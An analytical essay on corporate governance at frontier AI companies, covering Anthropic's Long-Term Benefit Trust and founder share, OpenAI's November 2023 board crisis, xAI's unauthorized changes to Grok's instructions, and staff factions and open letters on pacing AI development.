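Anthropic's founders thought that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to anyone except shareholders. When it closed its Series C funding round, the company therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds and which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who designed the arrangement explained that the number would increase gradually. The trustees can now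 elect and remove four of the seven directors.

The trust's hold on the board has been less secure than those numbers suggest. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pieced together its record from public announcements. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The trust lost that majority 38 days later, on 22 May, when another of its choices, Jay Kreps, stepped down, leaving it with three of the six remaining directors. Four months later one of the seven seats was still vacant, according to a report by The Information cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

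Kingston was also unsure which directors Anthropic was counting. He first assumed that they included Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but later thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders. After reading the registration statement, the commentator thezvi cautions that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. If a founder holds one of the trust's seats, the trust could have a board majority on paper and still lose a vote in which the founders voted together.

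The founders' 50.1 per cent comes from a single Class F share held by a company called Founder LLC. That share also votes in the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If Anthropic issues more shares to the public, the weight of the founders' share adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority usually decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four founders can therefore direct the whole 50.1 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would need three allies. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share generally votes in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A shares that the public buys.

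The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote as they like. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's own shares carry 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing. If all seven agreed, they would cast a little over 61 per cent of the votes.

This power is recent. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the seven published drafts of Anthropic's registration statement. The first draft had no founders' share and left control with the trust. A later draft added the share, with no expiry date. Anthropic gave its founders this new defence against shareholders just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The change is equally consistent with fearing market pressure on the mission and with wanting to keep power. The share gives outside investors almost no chance of a successful revolt, but it also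 makes the founders stronger opponents of the trust if they themselves want to move fast.

Listing rules add to the founders' influence. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, but KSL's account gives Anthropic's committee no such power.

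### Who can change or end the trust

Long before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. The obvious worry at the time was Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic raised in the year before TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* appeared in 2024.

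*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a close reading of the company's earlier charter, found that changing the trust's powers required the agreement of a set threshold of stockholders and at least 75 per cent of the board. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the trust would have had to vote to weaken it. This protected the trust substantially, provided it chose loyal directors. However, the charter covers only the powers attached to the trust's stock. A separate agreement governs the trust itself and may have had different conditions for amendment.

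According to Fortune, a supermajority of investors could still terminate Anthropic's trust when the company filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026. Fortune describes a paper that favours Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's and identifies this power as the main difference between them. That preference makes sense for investors, who can use the power to remove trustees who misuse their capital, but someone relying on the trust to resist investors would see it as the trust's greatest weakness.

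Published accounts of the final prospectus don't establish whether that power survived the listing. Libnanews reports that the trust's stock has its own conditions for amendment, without listing them, and Stokel-Walker writes that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. The account by thezvi is the most specific, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the main threat to the trust now comes from inside the company.

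Employees' part in this depends on their Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits. Business Standard described the shares' limited votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. According to thezvi, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Google and Amazon hold the mostly non-voting Class N shares. The listing has therefore reduced the danger that these two cloud suppliers would vote to abolish the trust, and may have given employees the deciding votes.

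The founders' share can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Even a mass departure would leave the share in place for about a year and a half. After that, the trust would keep its four seats if its own stock was still in force, and Class A shareholders would elect the other three directors. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would stop investors from replacing all their directors at one meeting.

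### Founder and parent control elsewhere

At Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, no trust or non-profit chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and its charter gives him control of the shareholder vote. A director who blocked a release he wanted would need his support to be re-elected. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would issue non-voting shares to its existing shareholders, which The Legal 500 describes as preserving his control. A shareholder has challenged the plan in court. One newsletter author expects the challenge to be less successful than a similar one at another company, because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg his votes.

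Meta's record on children's safety shows how little other shareholders can do against such a founder. For years the company resisted activists' attempts to raise the subject at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Legal liability seems to have achieved what shareholder votes could not, although the case concerned social media and not AI models.

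xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose own listing concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk. Google DeepMind belongs to Google and therefore to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose management can overrule the laboratory's leaders. Any of these companies could still choose to be careful, and a controlling founder who wanted to delay a model could do so faster than any committee. But if the founder or the parent wants to go ahead, nobody inside has an independent legal power to refuse.

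### A release that the founders want

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, the founders want to sell it, and the four directors elected by the trust consider its safeguards inadequate. The dispute might never reach those directors because, as the legal scholar Kevin Frazier noticed, no explicit mandate requires it to. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a board can run the company itself or leave decisions to its executives. The directors could therefore make this decision themselves, but unless they do, the chief executive can presumably sell the model.

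If the directors hear of the plan in time and call a vote with all seven seats filled, they win by four to three. The founders' 50.1 per cent doesn't help them, because it counts only in shareholder votes and a release doesn't need one. But if one of the four changes sides, the founders win. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, as one of the seven was in September 2026, the vote is tied at three to three and the motion to stop the release fails. The release then goes ahead, unless a rule requires the board to approve releases, in which case the same tie would block it. There is no clear rule on who decides, so a tie could lead to either outcome.

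A chief executive who ignored a vote against him would risk his job, since the majority that voted to stop the model could also dismiss him. The founders couldn't retaliate by voting the four directors out, because only the trust can remove them. The founders could ask the trustees to remove the four, but the trustees could just as well replace a director who had sided with the founders.

The founders' remaining legal option would be to change the trust's powers, which on thezvi's reading would require the employees' votes. According to the equity claim, staff who own a piece of future profits push a company towards growth. The Class E shares complicate this, because employees who have pledged shares to charity won't keep the proceeds. The value of their gift still rises with the share price, but they may also care a good deal about safety, so nobody can tell from the share classes alone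 how they would vote.

The founders could also threaten to resign. The company would then lose its leaders at once, while the founders' share might last another year and a half or longer, depending on who counts as an eligible founder. No share class protects the board from such a threat. The trust's directors therefore have the stronger legal position in a single vote, provided their seats are full and they vote together, but the founders would have more ways to win a dispute that lasted for months.

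In an equivalent dispute at OpenAI, the SSC could halt the release without winning a vote on the PBC's board, and the chief executive would have to persuade the committee or get the Foundation's board to change the committee's members. OpenAI's documents specify more clearly who can block a particular model's release. Anthropic's trustees are better insulated from financial pressure, but they can act only by choosing directors and giving advice.

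### Information, time and will

A legal power is useful only if its holders know when to use it. Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This helps if the board is about to sell the company, but it may not help if executives decide on a release themselves, because there is no board action to announce. OpenAI's SSC has a similar problem if it relies on the company's own assessments.

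Time is also a constraint. An SSC that already has the facts can halt a model in one meeting. If Anthropic's trustees were disappointed with the directors they had chosen, they would have to remove them, find replacements and wait for the new board to act. The trust's empty seat took far longer to fill than a company needs to release a model. A trust with this kind of power can influence a company over several years, but it is poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch.

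The documents do even less to ensure that anyone will want to use these powers. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". By August 2026 Kingston listed only three: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, praising his background in law, governance and international affairs, but Kingston doesn't list him.

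Kingston worries that the trustees know a good deal about economics and foreign policy but less about the danger of losing control of an AI system. Thezvi similarly describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust can hire experts, so this isn't a fatal weakness, but trustees without that expertise would find it harder to reject confident advice from the company's scientists.

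The trust is designed so that its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and one of those directors, holds 9,410 shares. A charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more at the listing. He wouldn't profit personally from the fund's shares, and the holdings aren't evidence that he would favour a risky release.

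After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at his company. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, which would give those four enough votes to dismiss a chief executive. But they would then have to keep the company running with staff, investors and suppliers who might all want the chief executive back.

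## OpenAI's board against its staff and investors, November 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's staff, investors and main supplier all opposed the decision. The episode is the most direct test so far of whether a board's legal power holds against such opposition.

### The five days

A non-profit then controlled the company that employed OpenAI's staff and sold its products. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how little investors could demand of the non-profit. Its directors were apparently obliged only to serve its mission. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the company and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no vote on the board. OpenAI had warned investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors also had little recourse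 in court, because usually only a fellow director or a state attorney general can sue a non-profit's directors for neglecting their duties.

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair, ran the business, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who, according to OpenAI's announcement (2023), held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the outsiders had four votes, enough to outvote Altman and Brockman.

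At noon on Friday 17 November, the four told Altman by video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions three more reported departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

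Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only minutes before it happened. It publicly promised to work with Murati and privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital led other investors in pressing for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever later confirmed under oath.

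On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

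The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, but later gave up that right because of antitrust concerns. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

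The employees had money at stake that week. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard chapter, points out that investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of staff shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The purchase went ahead in February 2024, with Thrive Capital as the buyer. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion, so, ignoring dilution, an employee could sell shares previously worth $1 million for about $2.8 million. If the company had collapsed, those shares might have been worth nothing.

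### Why the directors dismissed him

The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, but it gave no examples. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the board had aimed to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. Press reports attributed the dismissal partly to worries about the speed of commercialisation, and described a clash over a paper in which Toner had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board had also learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

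The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his dismissal, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The directors who commissioned the review had kept Altman as chief executive, so they had some interest in that conclusion.

Toner and McCauley gave sworn testimony in the spring of 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a rival. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's charitable purpose, and wanted the court to remove Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance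 to oversight. McCauley testified that the board had heard similar concerns from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Sutskever's evidence was the most detailed. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman denied being dishonest. Sutskever's account is somewhat more credible than Toner's and McCauley's because they were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, while he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI and stood to lose money if his testimony damaged the company. However, he now runs an AI company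 of his own.

Toner's account barely changed between 2023 and 2026. All the accounts agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but they disagree about whether safety concerns contributed to his firing. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe to release. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He was a paid witness for Musk, and his opinion assumed that the allegation was true.

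The testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI adds a good deal of evidence about why the directors removed Altman, but the verdict adds none. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reports that the judge adopted this advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the dispute over the directors' reasons. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the main questions were whether early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves.

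### Staff and suppliers with a share in the profits

The Harvard chapter's claim about equity can explain why the board lost, whether or not the board was right about Altman. Start-ups usually can't afford to pay scarce researchers entirely in cash, so they pay partly in shares. Employees paid only a salary tend to prefer a stable company, because they might lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails. Shares offer a large gain if the strategy succeeds, and AI researchers have little reason to fear unemployment. Researchers with shares therefore want growth as much as investors do.

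Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI's growth and power over its work. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had targeted a $92 billion return on its investment, according to the Miami Herald. Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff made the combined pressure from the staff and Microsoft much stronger. Without it, 700 employees would have had to find work separately, and Microsoft could have withheld computing power but not replaced OpenAI's researchers.

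This explains the board's weakness well, but it shows less convincingly that the pursuit of profit moved people to use their power. Sutskever had a large stake in the company and still voted to dismiss Altman, so equity didn't determine his first decision. Amoral drift is a gradual loss of a company's social commitments, so restoring a chief executive is drift only if it made the company less careful, which would have to be established from its later decisions.

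The chapter's proposed remedies show the same difficulty. One is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, but the goals are hard to measure and some dangers may appear only after the shares have been paid out. Such shares might have made employees more cautious about releasing a product, but they would have become as worthless as ordinary shares if the company had collapsed, so employees would have had the same reason to sign the letter. Paying staff in cash borrowed from lenders who support the mission would have removed that reason, but the chapter concedes that there may not be enough such lenders.

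### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians who answer to nobody may act so drastically that they hurt investors and defeat their own purpose, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their examples are OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. This risk is in addition to the usual criticism, that guardians will give way to investors.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine directors would choose their own colleagues and successors. These directors could protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the contract of its Israeli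 licensee, who sold ice cream in territory Israel controlled beyond its 1967 borders.

Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. The directors' attempt to end sales therefore led Unilever, in 2022, to give the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and those territories permanently. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, and the new parent company introduced term limits that disqualified three of the independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

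Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later started rival companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have caused either crisis. Fried is not a complete outsider, because he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper covers.

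However, OpenAI's investors were only threatened with losses, largely because of the response to the dismissal. Three months later the company was worth far more than before. The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is stronger, since they wanted a new chief executive and ended up losing their seats. It is harder to show that they made OpenAI less safe, because researchers leave for many reasons, and Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well" have become less safe. They also accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, perhaps even dislike of Altman.

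The two boards also lost in different ways. Unilever won because it controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and, through the chief executive, its employees. OpenAI's investors had no such legal control. Fried and Reiter prefer a "kill switch", like the one that let Anthropic's investors end the company's trust. OpenAI's investors had none, but with the employees' help they still got most of the directors removed in five days. Directors might realise earlier that they can't ignore investors if there were a formal switch, but in 2023 the staff could already do what the switch was supposed to do.

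### A badly prepared dismissal

Perhaps the board had enough power and used it badly. The directors gave their largest investor no time to prepare. Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", yet the board lost her support within three days of promoting her. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff. The board needed to persuade 770 people that the dismissal was necessary. It had 52 pages of allegations but gave the staff one vague sentence. McCauley said the board heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

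The Harvard chapter, written by anonymous students, also allows for this explanation, suggesting that the board may have misjudged its staff and Microsoft because it was so far from the company's daily work. If so, the independence that freed the outside directors from financial pressure also left them badly informed about how others would react.

The board had a reason for secrecy before the announcement. If it had warned Microsoft a week ahead, Altman might have heard of the plan and organised his supporters first. That doesn't explain the board's silence afterwards, when he already knew. The directors may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect colleagues who had complained, but staff heard a detailed case only from Altman's side.

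Nobody can know whether the dismissal would have lasted if the board had explained it better. The closest test is the trial, when Sutskever and former directors made their accusations in public and under oath, and Altman kept his job. This suggests that disclosure wouldn't have saved the dismissal, but the evidence is weak. By then the allegations were more than two years old, and employees had even more to lose from another crisis because OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

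### A faction with a market price

The employees fit the definition of a faction. They had enough leverage to reverse a decision that the company's rules assigned to the board. But much of that leverage came from the market. Outside investors set the price of the employees' shares, and a competitor offered them jobs. Internal revolt and commercial pressure therefore both contributed to the result.

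Their motives are just as hard to classify. Brockman and, reportedly, three others left on the Friday, before Microsoft had made its offer. That looks like loyalty or anger at the board's behaviour, although people with their skills could expect to find well-paid work. Sutskever said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. His shareholding did not change between Friday and Monday, so something else must have changed his mind, most plausibly the higher risk of collapse. But a collapse would have destroyed his shares as well as the research, and even he might not know how much each mattered to him.

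With the company's share register and a record of when each person signed, a researcher could get further. The motives predict different patterns.

| Motive | What the records would show if it dominated |
|---|---|
| Equity | Employees with large holdings to sell signed earlier than colleagues of similar rank and service with little to sell |
| Loyalty | Employees who had worked closely with Altman or Brockman signed early, however many shares they owned |
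| Fear of collapse | Most people signed only after the resignations and Microsoft's offer made it doubtful that OpenAI could survive |
| Pressure from colleagues | Whole teams signed within minutes of each other, and private messages revealed less enthusiasm than the letter |

The final count is little help in working out why employees signed. About 91 per cent of the staff did, so nearly all must have signed regardless of their pay or how well they knew Altman. It would be more useful to know the order in which people signed, who the 70 or so refusers were, and what terms Microsoft offered. If Microsoft had promised to replace the value of employees' OpenAI shares, even somebody who cared only about money could have carried out the threat to leave at little cost. If it hadn't, leaving would have meant a substantial financial loss, and the employees were either bluffing or motivated by something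 besides equity.

### How much one defeat proves

The dismissal shows that a legal power to remove the chief executive is not enough to control him. Altman said on a podcast that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a kind of governance failure. At the trial, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, he clarified under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. The directors themselves used their legal authority to reverse the dismissal because they thought the alternative was worse.

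The board's defeat is also evidence against the governance claim, which predicts that such a decision will stand. That evidence is weaker the worse the board handled the dismissal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-prepared board with these powers would lose two times in ten if the governance claim is right and seven times in ten if the incentives claim is right. Its defeat would then multiply the odds in favour of the incentives claim by 3.5. If a badly prepared board would lose six times in ten under the first claim and nine under the second, its defeat would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The board prepared poorly in several respects, so the lower figure is probably closer.

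A single case can't show how often boards lose such disputes, or whether OpenAI would have behaved more safely under another chief executive. Later cases won't be fully independent of this one, because directors throughout the industry know what happened to Toner and McCauley. A board that never tries to dismiss its chief executive may be satisfied with him, or may expect to lose.

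## Groups inside the companies and the controls on them

In 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave together. Even without a crisis, a small team can influence which experiments get computing power or whether a worrying test result counts as a problem, and outsiders rarely hear about it.

### How a group gains power over its managers

Scarce skill is the most obvious source of a group's power. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year, and a company that loses them can't replace them quickly. The commentary predicts that such employees will press mostly for caution, because they have less reason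 than executives to maximise the share price. The staff revolt of 2023 doesn't fit this prediction well, since many of the employees who restored Altman owned shares.

Skill becomes power when an employee can plausibly leave. Suppose a team has broken a safety rule. The chief executive thinks that punishing it would make the team leave with probability *q*, at a cost *L* to the company. Overlooking the breach has an expected cost *d*, which includes any later breaches it encourages. If the chief executive cares only about the company's losses, the team gets punished only when

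*d* > *qL*.

In an invented example, if losing a team would cost a company $2 billion and there is a one in ten chance that the team would leave if punished, the expected cost of punishing it is $200 million. The company would then not punish a breach with an expected cost of $50 million. If the chance of leaving were one in a hundred, the expected cost of punishment would be $20 million, and the company would punish the same breach. Competition raises *L*, the cost of losing the team, because a rival may hire it.

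Groups also gain influence by controlling computing power. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, then a research leader there, wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to supply. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but other leaders backed him, and he soon became a vice-president. A group that gets most of the chips also tends to produce the results that justify its next allocation.

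Managers also depend on teams for information. A team can choose which tests to run and how long to say a repair will take, without lying. The manager could ask another expert, but the only people who understand the system may be on that team.

Automation could shift this power away from researchers. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that companies have a strong incentive to automate the work of their own researchers, their scarcest and most valuable labour. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic listing Anthropic's recent conduct says that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. As that share grows, executives will worry less about resignation threats from cautious and ambitious researchers alike, and power will move to whoever controls the chips and the strongest internal models.

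### Whether leaders can contain a faction

The case for disciplined leadership starts with the fact that when a team leaves, the company keeps the chips, the trained models and the authority to release them. Brookings concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas. Before a team becomes indispensable, a leader can also spread its knowledge across several teams, limit access to important systems and punish the first breach. Leaving together is also hard to organise, because each member would prefer the others to resign while their own shares vest. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI employees in 2023 removed much of that difficulty.

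A sceptic can accept all this and reply that these powers work only if leaders want to use them. The chief executive has to estimate *d*, the harm from overlooking a breach, and gets much of the information from the team that committed it. He may also share the team's aims, since few executives want to punish people for getting a model out before a rival. Losing the fastest team would hurt the company most when a competitor is close behind, which is also when the team has most reason to skip a check. If the chief executive leads the faction himself, only the board can discipline him.

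The public record has more examples of leaders restraining groups that wanted caution than restraining groups that wanted speed. That may reflect leaders' preferences, but it is also partly because a group that wants to move faster is harder to notice when executives agree with it, since the result looks like ordinary company policy.

### Grok's changed instructions

In two incidents, xAI said that an employee had acted without permission. In February 2025, users of its chatbot, Grok, found that it had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

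On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the review process. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI's account of its weak controls is credible because it embarrassed the company. Its account of who was responsible is easier to doubt. A rogue employee is a convenient culprit, and xAI didn't name the person behind the May change or publish records that would let outsiders check the story. Both changes also suited views that Musk had expressed in public. An employee may have guessed what the owner would like, or somebody senior may have asked for the change. Even if the employee acted alone, strict leadership would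 have prevented it only if staff expected Musk to punish people for trying to please him.

### Safety teams and departures at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

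OpenAI acknowledged that it made the promise and dissolved the team. The claim that it didn't honour the promise comes from insiders. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed sources told journalists that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests. The promise was also loose, with no yearly schedule, and it was tied to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If that supply had later grown tenfold, the team's 20 per cent would have been 2 per cent of the total.

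*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 Interconnects commentary, argues that OpenAI could no longer keep such a promise as competition and its need for capital grew. Company politics could explain the outcome equally well. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months before leaving the company himself, and the team may simply have lost its protector. The episode is good evidence that executives can contain a cautious faction, but it doesn't show whether market pressure was their reason for doing so.

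OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker case because it had no authority over releases. The company created it in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and disbanded it in February 2026, calling the change a routine reorganisation. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. The team's main job was to explain and promote the company's mission to staff and the public, so its closure removed an internal advocate.

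Other dissenters had left years earlier, including Amodei and several colleagues, who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. By their own account, they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and no longer trusted them. But this group had also pressed for speed. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. He thought a lead would give OpenAI time for safety work, but scaling the models quickly also advanced the technology.

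The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI didn't stop the company, which released ChatGPT in late 2022. It also created another competitor, and in most of the models of racing, an extra competitor raises the danger. Interconnects notes that Anthropic said at its founding that it did not want to contribute to an arms race, yet by 2024 many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model. But Anthropic also published the first safety framework, which other companies imitated. Whether the departure made AI development safer overall depends on how much those frameworks restrain the companies that adopted them.

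### The staff letter

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

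The number of signatures rose quickly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July. A later copy of the letter had 1,171, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the day after publication. He also reproduced a breakdown by company that Andrew Trask compiled by searching the list of names and taking staff numbers from LinkedIn.

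| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable record of who works at a company. The gap between the companies is large enough that it would remain even if the percentages were well off, but it has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about the pace of AI, or its employees may have found signing easier because their chief executive had also signed. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

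Some news coverage exaggerated the request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described staff urging the government to slow development, but the signatories had asked for the means to slow it later. This narrower request attracted people who disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Achiam hoped the resulting rules wouldn't become excessive.

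The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so it is hard to call the signatories a faction. Nobody threatened to resign or asked an employer to cancel a training run. The letter is better evidence that executives and staff agreed about the competitive pressure on their companies than that staff could free the companies from it.

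### One researcher leaves and another stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest on 8 September 2026. He worked there on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* reports that he moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. When he resigned, he said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

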